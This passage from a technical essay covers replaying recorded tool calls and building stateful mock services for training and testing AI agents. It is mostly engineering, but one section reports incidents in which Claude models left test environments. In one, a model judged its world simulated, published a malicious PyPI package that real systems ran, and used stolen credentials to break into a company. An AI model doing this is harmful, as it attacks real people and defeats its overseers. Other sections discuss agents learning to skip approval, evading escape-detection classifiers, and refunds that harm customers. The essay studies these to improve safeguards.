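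If each call matches the recording independently with probability h, all n calls in an episode match with probability hⁿ. For a 20-call episode, this is about 12 percent when h = 0.9, 36 percent when h = 0.95, and 82 percent when h = 0.99. Keeping half of all 20-call episodes on the recording would require a match rate of about 96.6 percent per call.

Measured rates for exact matching are far lower. Versteeg and colleagues held back a tenth of their recorded traffic and looked up each held-back request in the rest. The lookup returned a valid response for 50 percent of requests in one protocol, because its acknowledgement messages were all identical, and for 0.5 percent in another. They counted a response as valid if it had the right format and came from the right type of operation, even if it described the wrong person. Lu and colleagues found an exact match in their cache for 42.2 percent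 of an agent's calls during training. At that rate, five independent calls in a row would all match about 1 percent of the time.

The independence assumption is wrong, though, and the errors go in both directions. The exact formula replaces hⁿ with a product:

P(no miss in n calls) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

where hᵢ is the probability that call i matches, given that every earlier call did. These probabilities vary with the step. In the repeated runs that Kelly summarised, 60 percent of first divergences came within the first two steps, as Yagubyan reports in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026). An agent that gets past the opening may therefore be more likely to match later on.

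Argument consistency also varied by task in Yagubyan's runs, averaging 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on ambiguous ones. Suppose half of a developer's episodes always match the recording and the other half match on 80 percent of calls. The average match rate is still 0.9, but about 51 percent of 20-call episodes will have no misses, instead of the 12 percent expected if every call had a 90 percent chance of matching. Almost all of the episodes without misses will be easy ones, so discarding every episode with a miss would remove most of the ambiguous cases from the training data.

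Misses tend to cluster after the agent leaves the recorded path. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) observes that small differences in tool outputs can send an agent down a different path even when its decoding is deterministic. An error message in place of a receipt is a large difference, and the agent may respond by retrying, apologising to the customer or looking for another tool, none of which the recorded agent had reason to do.

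Even without errors, agents often depart from their own earlier runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions, using stateless search tools. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 70B's runs diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did so on 4 to 6 percent. A match rate measured with one model may therefore be a poor guide to another's, and a model in training changes from week to week.

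### Whether agents notice a wrong response

Evidence suggests that agents often miss stale or contradictory results, which makes these failures more than a nuisance. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted one fault into each of a series of tasks that used stateful tools, such as a file system and a trading account. Some faults produced an explicit error, while others let the call succeed but changed the returned value, for instance by moving a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

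The six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error and 58.8 percent of trials with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how often they detected the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials without an inserted fault, partly because the tools produce genuine errors. Adding an instruction to check every result made no difference. Reasoning models noticed problems somewhat less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their plans somewhat more often, with no net effect on recovery. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

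Kraishan's results also suggest that a miss could change the outcome of an episode if the agent interprets it as "this tool doesn't work." He counted an agent as having recovered from a fault if it reached the same final state as its own run without a fault. Two fault-free runs reached the same final state 63.3 percent of the time. Timeouts and wrong values did not clearly lower this rate, but reporting a tool as unavailable cut it to 39.9 percent.

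A stale read is in principle easier to catch than an altered number, because it contradicts something the agent has already seen, but models are particularly weak at handling contradictions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should complete one and decline or query the other. In one pair, a file's metadata gave its version as 2024 while a registry said 2025. Conflicting evidence of this kind was the hardest of eight categories, and the models handled both tasks in a pair correctly only 28 percent of the time on average.

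*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested something closer to replay by giving agents real, unaltered tool results in situations where the results no longer applied. Most models acted on them, but susceptibility varied widely, so developers should test the model they plan to train.

Noticing the problem may not help the agent much. Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a warning to suspicious results, along with a list of other tools the agent could use. Completion of ToolMaze tasks rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent across four models, but in separate tests the gain disappeared when they removed the list. An agent in a replay is much like one without the list, because a call to another tool will often have no recorded response either.

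An agent might instead conclude that the service is fake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines an incident during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute, found that most of the models tested considered, in more than half of their runs, whether internet services were simulated. It warns that results are weaker evidence about deployment if models behave differently because they identify an environment as simulated. A refund that vanishes from the account could prompt this suspicion, though the investigation did not test replayed responses.

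### Why careful agents may miss more often

A recording contains the requests that one agent made. If that agent was careless, it probably did not check a customer's account after issuing a refund, ask a supervisor or reverse a mistake. An agent that does these things will make requests that have no recorded response, while one that repeats the careless run will match at every step. These misses may therefore penalise the conduct that safety training is meant to reward. This inference from how developers make recordings needs testing.

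Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that recorded agents will often be careless. The models they tested acted correctly on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have completed, but held back on only 59.1 percent of those they should have declined or asked about. When the warning sign appeared in a tool result, 74 percent of the agents that failed to stop had already seen it. Several cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The models were no more reliable at holding back when the task would change the service's state.

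Training could amplify the problem. Suppose the agent attempts the torn-shirt task eight times. In six attempts it refunds $80 at once and scores 1. In the other two it asks the supervisor, gets an error, stops and scores 0. The average score is 0.75, so a training method that rewards each attempt by its difference from the average gives +0.25 to each hasty refund and −0.75 to each attempt that asked. The agent learns to stop asking, although nothing was wrong with the question.

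Checking before a retry could work even less well in a replay, which may return a false response instead of an error. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested an agent that had to set up a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message in a simulated service with frequent faults. At the highest fault rate, retrying without checking caused duplicate actions in 72 percent of runs. Software that checked the service's state before any retry reduced this to 20 percent. The comparison favors checking, since the first agent's prompt told it not to check, but checking is still a sound way to prevent duplicates as long as it returns the current state. If a replay returned the state from before the write, the check would show that nothing had happened, and the write would be repeated.

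The bias against cautious agents might be small. Reckless agents also leave the recorded path, and a refund to the wrong customer will miss too if the charge is part of the key. Developers can have careful people make the recordings, or combine many runs, some of which will include the checks. Looking up a charge is so common that most recordings will contain at least one example, although its response may be stale. The size of the bias depends on whether cautious requests miss more often than careless ones, and by how much.

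Developers could measure whether replay penalises caution by labelling the requests in a batch of episodes as checking, asking, undoing or going ahead, and comparing the miss rate for each label. They would also need to look for stale responses among the hits, since these penalise checking without producing a miss. They could then run the same agent on the same tasks with a stand-in that keeps state. If scores rise more for the cautious episodes than for the others, replay was holding the cautious episodes' scores down.

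## Answering requests the recording does not contain

Developers who replay a recording have to decide in advance how to answer requests it does not contain, and the choice can affect training as much as the recording does. Suppose a new agent handles the customer with the torn shirt and asks to refund $40, but the recorded agent refunded the full $80. The developers have five options.

| Policy | What the agent sees | Effect on training | When it is right |
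|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the episode | Nothing more | Depends on whether the developers score the episode or discard it | Reproducing one particular run, or testing a code change |
| Return an error | A failed refund | Discourages new requests, including good ones | Tasks that an agent can complete properly without the missing response |
| Return the nearest recorded response | A receipt for $80 | Rewards or punishes the agent for acting on false information | Searches where a slightly different request has the same answer |
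| Generate a response | A believable receipt for $40 | Useful if the response is accurate and later responses agree with it | Read-only tools with many similar recorded calls |
| Pass the request to the live service | A genuine receipt, and $40 leaves the account | Accurate for that call, with real consequences | Harmless reads that do not depend on the replayed events |

### Stopping the episode

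By default, any divergence ends a mocked NovaFabric replay with exit code 1 and leaves a record of what diverged, according to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's description of the October 2026 version. A divergence can be a model call with no recorded response, a tool call that matches nothing, or a recorded response that the replay never used. He calls this rule "fail-closed" because the replay halts in doubtful cases. Separate exit codes cover an unusable recording (2), a tool substitution that NovaFabric cannot enforce (3) and a run that exceeds 600 seconds (124), so an automated test can usually distinguish a run that diverged from one that never started.

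NovaFabric replays the model's outputs along with the tool results, so a divergence probably means that someone changed the surrounding code. With a live model, the rule that a replay fails if it leaves a recorded response unused would be too strict, because it would fail an agent that skips an unnecessary second lookup.

In permissive mode, NovaFabric warns at each divergence and continues. If the agent calls its model through an interface that NovaFabric cannot replay, that call goes to the real provider. NovaFabric controls tool calls separately, classifying each tool by what it can change and running an unmatched call live only if the operator has enabled that tool's class. A ban in the replay's settings file applies even in permissive mode. But NovaFabric classifies every call through the Model Context Protocol as "unknown", so an operator who enables that class to allow a lookup also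 allows refunds. The October report contains no new experiments and leaves a fresh evaluation of tool replay to future work.

Developers training an agent also have to decide whether to score a stopped episode or discard it. In the earlier example of eight attempts at the torn-shirt task, giving a score of 0 to the two that asked a supervisor taught the agent to stop asking. If the developers discard those two instead, the other six all have the same score, and the agent learns nothing from the task. Discarding is safer, but it never rewards the agent for asking.

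Stopping at an unrecorded call works better for tests that a person will read. Shadow's *Sandboxed deterministic replay*, the documentation for a tool that compares versions of an agent, makes a strict policy the default for automated tests because it considers a tool missing from the original run a regression "by definition". That definition is too broad, since a new version that asks a supervisor before refunding $80 would fail the test even though the added step is an improvement. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to the company's replay tool Kitaru, treats an unrecorded call as information about the new agent's path. The developer can search more recordings for a match, supply a fixed result for that call, or let the agent receive an error.

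### Returning an error

Returning an error lets the episode continue, but the agent will interpret the error as if the real service had sent it. "Invalid amount" would suggest that the shop does not allow partial refunds. "Service unavailable" encourages retries that can never work, and Kraishan found that reporting a tool as unavailable hurt recovery far more than timeouts did. The least misleading message is probably that the test environment does not support the request and that nothing has changed, so the agent knows no money has moved. This message also reveals that the agent is in a test, which is a serious problem when measuring whether it behaves safely but matters little when it is learning to use tools.

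A bigger danger is that returning errors for unrecorded requests can make a task impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training environments that models can cheat, or cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. For example, if every approval request in a refund task returns an error but the grader gives full marks for a refund, the agent can score only by issuing the refund without approval.

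Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable in principle before they run it, because agents that reach a dead end often look for workarounds. Developers can check a replay the same way by writing out the requests a careful employee would make for each task, including the lookups and the approval, and sending them through the stand-in. If those requests cannot get full marks, the task needs repair before any agent trains on it.

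### Returning the nearest recorded response

*CacheRL* (Islam, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with a cache that nearly always returns something. The cache held 40,850 distinct calls to 1,185 tools, taken from existing trajectories. It looked first for an exact match, then for a similar call to the same tool, and if both failed it returned any stored result from that tool. About 50 percent of the model's calls matched exactly, 17 percent received the result of a similar call, and 33 percent received an arbitrary result from the right tool.

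Returning the result of a similar recorded request may be good enough for a search tool, but with a payment tool, an agent that refunds one customer could receive a receipt in another's name. Shadow offers a nearest-match policy that is even riskier, because it compares only argument names, not their values. Refund requests usually have the same two arguments, a charge and an amount, so any recorded refund request would count as a perfect match for any new one.

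Islam and colleagues recognised that bad matches would lead them to punish the model for the cache's failures, and they adjusted the reward accordingly:

R = α × R_answer + (1 − α) × R_process

R_answer is a language model's score for the final answer. R_process comes from fixed rules that check, among other things, whether the model called tools that exist and gave a non-empty answer. The weight on R_answer, α, is 0.6 if every call in the episode matched exactly, 0.3 if the worst match was a similar call, and 0.1 if any call returned an arbitrary result. If a wrong answer scores 0 and the process scores 0.9, the reward is 0.36 when every call matched exactly and 0.81 when one call returned an arbitrary result.

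This protects a model that the cache misled, but it equally protects a model that made its own mistake. The lenient weight may also apply to most episodes. The source trajectories average five tool calls. If each call independently had a 33 percent chance of an arbitrary result, about 86 percent of five-call episodes would contain at least one (1 − 0.67⁵). Matches and misses cluster, so the true share is probably lower. But in every episode with an arbitrary result, nine-tenths of the reward depends on the form of the agent's work and very little on whether the customer got the right refund.

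Removing the adjustment lowered performance by 17.2 percent. Islam and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning added little to what the model had already learned by imitating good trajectories. These results support discounting unreliable responses when a developer has to use them, but they are weak evidence that an agent can learn much from a cache that returns so many wrong responses.

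### Generating a response

The idea of backing up a cache with a language model goes back at least to Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*. They wanted to repair ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of online APIs, because published results had become impossible to reproduce within months. When they tested the APIs, only 44.4 percent of calls succeeded. Their replacement server handles each request in a fixed order:

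1. It looks in the cache for the same API and the same arguments, and returns the stored response if there is one.
2. If there is none, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API does not work, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the API's documentation and up to five real calls from the cache.
4. The server saves the new response, real or generated, for next time.

Saving the response makes the benchmark repeatable, since two agents that send the same request get the same answer. Invented answers are saved too, and are returned as exact matches when the request is repeated. Unless the cache labels each entry with its source, nobody can later tell what the API returned from what GPT-4 Turbo guessed. The second step is acceptable for a film database, but it would send a refund agent's unrecorded requests to the real payment service. MirrorAPI, a later project, trains a model specifically to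 imitate APIs.

*GroupTravelBench* (2026) directly compares generated and live responses. Its agents plan group trips with ten tools, including maps, flights and trains, backed by more than 250,000 cached records. In the offline setting, a language model answers cache misses using similar cached calls as examples. Four agents each did the tasks both offline and with live APIs. The cache answered between 37 and 67 percent of their calls, depending on the agent, and the model answered the rest. Scores barely changed. The largest difference in the combined percentage score was 0.55 points, for GPT-5.1. The paper describes all the differences as well within the variation across repeated runs, but this one exceeds GPT-5.1's standard deviation of 0.21. It is still too small to matter in practice.

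These travel tools only look things up, and a slightly wrong train time seldom changes whether a plan is good. A refund is harder to simulate because later responses have to agree with the generated one. Suppose the language model writes a sensible receipt for the $40 refund, and the agent then looks up the charge. That lookup has an exact match in the recording, so a cache that always takes priority returns "$80 paid, $0 refunded", which contradicts the receipt. Once the language model has answered a write, it should also answer later reads that the write could affect, with the history of the episode as input.

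### Firefly: exploring first, then writing the tasks

*Firefly* combines replay, generation and errors, and Lu and colleagues counted how often each occurs. They also reversed the usual order of work by exploring the real servers first and then writing tasks that the recording could answer.

A language model first judged which tools could use each other's outputs, which produced about 83,000 links among the 993 tools. A strong model then followed these links on the live servers, and the developers saved every call it made. From each exploration, a model chose some of the results and wrote a question that those results answer. For example, one task is to find whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first and how many years apart, which two recorded lookups of domain registrations answer. Automatic checks left 5,144 tasks, 200 of them for testing.

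This order of work ensures that the recording contains at least one complete sequence of requests leading to each answer. That is nearly all an agent needs for a factual question, but a complete sequence for a refund may still be wrong, as when the recorded agent refunds $80 for a $40 shirt.

During training and testing, a simulator answered the agent's calls in two stages. In the first, a simple program compared the request with the cache. If the arguments were byte-for-byte identical, it returned the stored output. If the cache held nothing similar, it returned an error, although in practice this never happened. Otherwise it passed the closest recorded calls to a language model, which had three choices:

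- If the request meant the same as a recorded one, for instance because only a plural differed, the model returned the recorded output unchanged.
- If a minor detail differed, such as a request for CSV where the recording had JSON, the model wrote a new response based on the recorded outputs.
- If the request differed in meaning from every recorded call it had, the model returned an error.

The program ranked calls from the current task's exploration first, so that a tool whose output changes from day to day would return the result consistent with the stored answer.

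Lu and colleagues report these outcomes for the 124,765 calls in their 16 evaluations:

| Outcome | Share of calls | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Identical request found in the cache | 33.1% | Real output |
| Language model chose a recorded output | 18.4% | Real output, recorded for a slightly different request |
| Language model wrote a response | 13.8% | Generated output |
| Language model rejected the request | 34.7% | Error |

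The paper also reports that 78.9 percent of responses were byte-identical to real API outputs, but this figure excludes rejected calls. Of all calls, 51.5 percent returned real output and 65.3 percent returned either real or generated output (51.5/65.3 = 78.9 percent). The remaining calls, more than a third, returned errors. An identical copy can also be the wrong response, since in 18.4 percent of calls its accuracy depends on whether the language model correctly judged that two requests meant the same thing.

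Training in this environment raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the held-out tasks from 28.1 to 41.5 percent, close to the 42.2 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model. Training the same small model to imitate Claude's successful runs raised its score only to 38.5 percent. The scores depend somewhat on which language model simulates the responses missing from the recording. When Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both simulator and judge, scores were 4.2 points higher on average, though they improved over training in much the same pattern.

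#### Do the errors narrow what the agent learns?

The main objection, which Lu and colleagues raise themselves, is that an agent receives an error when it finds a valid new route. Training may therefore push the agent towards the routes that the exploring model happened to take.

Their reply compares how far the agents' calls departed from the recorded ones in successful and failed runs. In successful runs, 75.8 percent of calls matched the known route exactly, 10.4 percent departed from it slightly and 13.8 percent departed substantially, so an agent could leave the route and still succeed. In failed runs, 66.8 percent departed substantially. They conclude that the errors mostly affected requests that were wrong anyway, such as those about the wrong company. The untrained model showed the same relationship, which they take as evidence that the errors do not selectively shape what the agent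 learns.

The first figure is reassuring, but the second is ambiguous. Failed runs would contain many substantial departures whether their requests were wrong or the simulator rejected correct ones. The same pattern in the untrained model doesn't settle which, because that model used the same simulator and met the same errors. A more direct test would be to send a sample of the rejected requests to the real servers and count how many return something useful. This would be easy and fairly safe because Firefly's tools require no login and keep no state.

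Results on other benchmarks are better evidence that training did not severely narrow the model. On τ²-bench, the trained model's success rate rose from 49.1 to 62.7 percent on retail tasks and from 36.5 to 52.5 percent on airline tasks, but only from 18.9 to 20.4 percent on telecom tasks. It also improved on tasks that use real file systems and databases. A model that had only memorised Firefly's recorded routes would not have improved on these benchmarks.

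Those gains show that some skills carry over from stateless tools to stateful ones, but not that Firefly's simulator could replace a payment account or a mailbox, because Lu and colleagues first removed every server that kept state or needed a login. With a payment account, the simulator's first stage would return the old balance for a lookup made after a refund, without calling the language model.

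### Passing the request to the live service

Passing a request that is missing from the recording to the real service gives the agent a true response, but a refund request also issues a real refund. Kitaru currently sends every tool call to the real service unless the developer chooses a policy. ZenML's guide warns that a replayed refund call then "refunds the card again". If the network fails, the command that starts a replay may succeed on the server without the developer receiving confirmation. Retrying the command would start a second replay, and with live tools each replay would issue its own refund.

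The guide clearly warns developers to use recorded results or a fixed response for any tool with side effects. A safer design would use recorded results by default and require developers to name each tool that may run live, because those who haven't read the warning are the most likely to leave the setting unchanged.

Live reads can also return data that doesn't match the episode. Suppose the replay returns a recorded receipt for the $80 refund, and the agent's next lookup goes to the real account. The lookup may show no refund, because the episode never issued one there. Or the original refund from March may still be on the account, in which case the agent would see it even before issuing its own. Live reads are therefore suitable for information that the episode cannot affect, such as a public postcode directory, but not for the customer's charge.

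*TVCACHE* (2026) runs calls that have no stored result on a private copy of the software. It compares the agent's whole sequence of calls with sequences from earlier episodes and finds the longest matching beginning. If the entire sequence matches, it returns the stored result. Otherwise, it restores a snapshot taken after the last matching call and runs the remaining calls from there. If it has no snapshot, it runs the whole sequence in a fresh sandbox.

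This solves the stale lookup problem, because a lookup made after a refund has a different history from one made before it. Developers can also mark tools as stateless so that an extra lookup doesn't prevent a match. The method requires software that the developers can run and copy, such as a command line or their own database. A shop cannot take a snapshot of its payment company's systems, so it would first need a working imitation of them.

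### When a test reaches the real world by accident

A request can reach a live service even if nobody chose the live policy. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's systems. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found a setup document for the company's new programmers, with instructions to install a nonexistent package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

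The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the network was open. The model published a malicious package under the missing name to the real registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so it was there. One of them belonged to a security company. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to enter more of its infrastructure.

The fictional world named a real service, had no safe response ready for a request to it, and let that request through. Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose environment it was using, each believed that the machines had no connection. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incident or made it less likely:

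- a check of every route to the internet before the tests began
- monitoring of the logs while the tests ran
- a more thorough review of transcripts and network logs afterwards

The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

Anthropic found the problem only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. The two affected organisations that it could reach had noticed nothing.

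The model's own judgement was no safeguard. Early in the run it reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation. In August, Anthropic reported that it was resampling the models, with targeted changes to the environment, to study such decisions. An agent in a replay may well conclude that its surroundings are fake and be right about almost all of them, but still act on a real system through a connection that someone forgot to close.

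### Keeping unmatched requests away from real services

Test environments should deny network access by default. Under the practices Anthropic set out in August, a cybersecurity test should run with no outside connection except to the model's API, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. The block has to be outside the agent's process, in a firewall or the virtual machine's settings. Shadow can disable network calls within a Python program, but its documentation says this is not a security boundary. NovaFabric reports network connections during replay but does not block them. A simple check is to have the test environment request a harmless outside page at the start and refuse to run if the page loads.

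**Live credentials should stay out of the environment.** If the tools hold only invented keys, the payment service will reject any refund request that reaches it. Anthropic recommends keeping even the key for the model's API outside the environment. Developers can easily leave a real key in by accident. In Kitaru, for instance, a replayed agent inherits keys from the environment of the machine that runs it. But removing credentials does not make an open network safe, because some services, such as PyPI, let anyone create an account.

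**Fictional names should be ones that nobody can own.** In another of the three incidents, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the fictional target, found the real company, and got into a database with several hundred rows of its production data. Internet standards reserve endings such as .test and .invalid for uses like this, so no real shop can own shop.test. Public package registries have no equivalent ending, so the environment should contain its own registry, and the fictional documents should point there.

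**Only some misses should raise an alarm.** Firefly's simulator rejected more than a third of calls, nearly all of them presumably harmless mistakes or unusual questions, so an alarm for every miss would be useless. Developers should separate unrecorded requests to a service that has a stand-in from requests to a service that has none. The first kind is routine, and the replay can handle it with one of the policies above. The second kind means that the agent has tried to reach a service the developers did not plan for, and it should end the episode and alert a person. An unmatched request to move money or send a message should be treated the same way until someone has confirmed that it did not leave the environment.

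Anthropic now runs a classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape the test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For training, the company built a modified version designed to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. A fixed penalty for every alarm could create that incentive, so developers may do better to discard a stopped episode than to score it zero.

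Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. An agent wrongly told that it has no access has a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be part of the test.

Routine misses are worth keeping too, with the full request and the preceding calls. If agents keep asking for a supervisor or a partial refund, the developers know to record those responses next. When the right response depends on what the agent has already done, more recordings won't be enough, and the developers will have to write software that tracks the agent's earlier actions.

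## Building mock services that keep state

A stateful mock is a program that tracks the state of the service it imitates. The developer writes a function f that produces the response and a function g that updates the state. Because the mock works out each response from its own database, it can handle requests that nobody recorded. If the agent refunds $40 of an $80 charge, it gets a receipt for $40, and the next lookup shows $40 refunded. But if one of the mock's rules is wrong, it returns a wrong response whenever that rule applies, and the response looks as convincing as a correct one. Most of the work is therefore finding out what the real service does.

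### The parts of a mock

A mock of the shop's payment service, for example, accepts the same requests as the real one, with the same addresses and field names, so developers can switch the agent's tools over to it by changing a setting. It keeps its state in a database with tables for customers, charges and refunds. The database should also hold data the agent never sees directly, such as the idempotency keys already in use, the notifications waiting to go out, the simulated date and the counter that numbers new refunds.

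A mock needs a rule for each kind of write. For a refund, the code checks the request, adds a row to the refunds table, queues a notification and returns a receipt. If a check fails, it changes nothing and returns an error. The error has to be the right one because the agent partly relies on it to decide what to do next. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* page lists separate codes for an invalid API key (401), a valid request that failed (402), a conflict with another request (409) and too many requests (429). Waiting and retrying makes sense after a 429 but not after a 401. PayPal has separate errors for refunds that exceed the payments and for invoices whose current state does not allow refunds. If a mock returns a generic "bad request" for every failure, the agent can't tell these cases apart.

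The developer takes a snapshot by copying the database and restores it by copying the snapshot back. This fully resets the service only if the database holds all of the mock's state. If the program keeps its refund counter in memory instead, restoring the database doesn't reset the counter, so the first refund could be number 1 in one episode and number 8 in the next.

### The rules behind a refund

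A single refund involves a surprising number of rules. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, a shop can refund a charge in several parts until nothing is left, and any further attempt raises an error. If the charge was for A and the earlier refunds were r₁ to rₖ, a new refund x must satisfy

0 < x ≤ A − (r₁ + … + rₖ)

On the $80 charge, two refunds of $40 succeed and a third fails.

The mock also has to recognise retries. Combining Stripe's *Idempotent requests* with its error guide gives roughly this procedure for a refund request that carries an idempotency key:

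1. If the mock has stored a result under the key, it compares the new parameters with the original ones. If they are the same, it returns the stored result, even if that was a server error. If they differ, it returns an error.
2. If another request with the same key is still running, it returns a 409 and stores nothing.
3. If the parameters are invalid, it returns an error and stores nothing.
4. Otherwise it attempts the refund and stores the outcome under the key, whether that is a receipt or an error.

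A refund that exceeds the amount left on the charge could fail at step 3 or step 4. Which step it fails at affects what a retry returns, so the developer should check this on a test account.

Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the first version of its API, and reusing a key after its removal can execute a new request. The second version has a 30-day window and different replay behaviour. Chargebee, a billing company, has a 30-minute window. An agent that repeats a request after an hour is safe with Stripe but may repeat the operation with Chargebee, so developers can't copy the expiry rule from a mock of a different service.

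After a 500 error or a timeout from Stripe, programmers can't tell whether a refund went through, so they should look it up before they try again with a new idempotency key. A mock should therefore be able to return the same 500 whether or not the refund went through. If the mock's errors always mean that nothing happened, an agent can learn to skip the lookup.

If the stated reason for a refund is "fraudulent", Stripe also adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists. If an agent gave that reason when refunding a torn shirt, a replay that leaves the reason out of its match key would return an ordinary receipt, and nobody would notice that the agent had blocked the customer.

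A refund's state can change after the receipt. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the customer's bank may be unable to process a refund, and the money can take up to 30 days to return to the shop's balance. The shop then has to pay the customer some other way. If the shop's balance is too low, a card refund stays pending, while refunds to other payment methods fail. A person can cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only on Stripe's website. If a mock let the agent cancel a card refund through the API, the agent would learn that a mistake is easy to undo.

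Customers can also dispute a payment with their bank. Stripe warns that with bank debits, a customer may get the money twice if the shop issues a refund while the bank is handling a dispute. The agent's requests don't cause the dispute, so the developer has to script it as an event, such as "the bank opens a dispute on day 3". The mock then needs a clock that the developer can move forward, because an episode lasts minutes and a failed refund can take weeks.

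The shop learns of such events through webhooks, which are notifications the service sends to the shop's software. ChargeOver's *Order of Events*, from another billing company, warns that webhooks may arrive late and out of order, and Wise's *Event ordering* gives a similar warning about a money-transfer service. A mock can imitate this by giving each notification a random delay. If the snapshot includes the random number generator's state, every episode restored from it will have the same delays, provided the agent sends the same requests.

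### Email, cloud and database rules

In an email mock, the most important write is sending, because the sender can't take a delivered message back. Gmail's undo feature only delays sending by up to 30 seconds. The mock should also separate accepting a message from delivering it. Mail servers often accept a message and send back a bounce later, which arrives in the sender's inbox as a new email. If the mock rejects every mistyped address immediately, the agent never learns to look for bounces.

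A mock email service has to put replies in the right thread. In Gmail's API, a reply joins an existing conversation only if it includes the thread's identifier, refers to the earlier message in its headers and has a matching subject line. The API can also either move a message to the trash or delete it permanently. A mock that deletes the database row in both cases hides whether the agent could have reversed its mistake.

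A cloud mock has to refuse requests correctly, including any that exceed the caller's permissions. Amazon's virtual servers have optional termination protection, and while it is on, API requests to terminate the server fail. Anyone with the right permission can turn the protection off with another request. A good mock supports both requests, so that developers can see whether an agent respects the refusal or turns off the protection and tries again.

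New servers and permissions in cloud services also show the delayed visibility that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe. An agent that has only used a mock with instant updates may create a second server when the first doesn't appear immediately.

Mocking is less necessary for databases than for the other services because developers can usually run the same database software on a copy of the data. Substituting a simpler database is risky. SQLite is popular for mocks because it stores a whole database in one file, but by default it does not enforce foreign keys, the rules that can stop someone from deleting a customer who still has orders. By default, it also stores text in columns meant for numbers. PostgreSQL, a common choice for live systems, would reject both mistakes.

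Database products also differ in how they handle transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. In PostgreSQL, an agent can delete a table inside a transaction and then roll the deletion back, but in MySQL, deleting a table immediately commits the transaction.

No team will implement every rule of a real service, so it makes sense to start with the writes that are hardest to undo and the checks a careful employee would make before them. For everything else, the mock can return the same "not supported" error that a replay returns when a request has no matching recording.

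### ClawsBench's five services

Li and colleagues built each of ClawsBench's five mock services as a separate program with its own SQLite database, and checked the mocks against real accounts in more detail than most. They sent requests to real accounts and saved 169 request-response pairs as references. They then compared the mocks' responses with these references at every level of nesting, and wrote 328 automated tests to keep the response structure the same.

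| Service | Methods in the mock, out of those in the real API | Reference responses | Automated tests | Quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 62 of 67 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
| Calendar | 38 of 38 | 31 | 24 | 13 |
| Docs | 3 of 3 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Drive | 41 of 57 | 42 | 89 | 9 |
| Slack | 45 of 83 | 57 | 161 | 15 |
| Total | 189 of 248 | 169 | 328 | 65 |

The Docs mock has nine extra routes, which bring the total to 198. The team recorded surprising behaviours of the real APIs, or quirks, as it found them. Google Docs has only three methods but produced the most quirks, so the number of methods is a poor guide to how long a mock will take to build.

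The mocks leave out almost a quarter of the real methods, including 38 of Slack's 83. A call to one of these is in effect a replay miss, although developers can see in advance which calls will fail. Gmail also has only 33 reference responses for 62 methods, and Calendar has 31 for 38, so at least 36 methods have no real response to compare with.

The comparison exposed 11 recurring classes of bug, which the paper's appendix lists by frequency:

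| Class of bug | How the mock and the real service differed |
|---|---|
| Too much detail after a write | The mock returned the whole object, the real service only some of its fields |
| Null instead of absent | The mock included an empty field as "null", and the real service left it out |
| Shape that depends on format | The real service returned different fields for different format settings |
| Shape of an empty list | One returned `{}` and the other `{items: []}` |
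| Default fields | The mock returned every field, and the real service left out those with default values |
| Too much detail in lists | The mock gave full details for each item in a list |
| Fields that depend on subtype | Gmail's built-in labels and a user's own labels have different fields |
| Missing defaults | The mock lacked items that every real account has |
| Wrong nesting | The mock flattened inner levels or left out their fields |
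| Wrong side effect of a write | The mock followed the wrong rule for changing state |
| Fixed value for a computed field | The mock stored a value that the real service calculates each time |

Most of these concern the form of a response. Whether an empty field is null or absent may not matter to an agent reading the text, but it might crash a script the agent writes to process the response. The last two classes are the least frequent but probably the most harmful. If a mailbox's unread count stays at 12 after the agent has read every message, the agent may reasonably conclude that its requests did nothing.

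Li and colleagues fixed all 11 classes before testing any agents, but left two known differences from Google's APIs. The Calendar mock always includes two fields that Google sometimes omits. The Docs mock handles comments and sharing permissions itself, whereas Google handles them through Drive. An agent trained to use the mock's addresses for these would get errors from Google. The mocks also have no rate limits, delays or simultaneous users.

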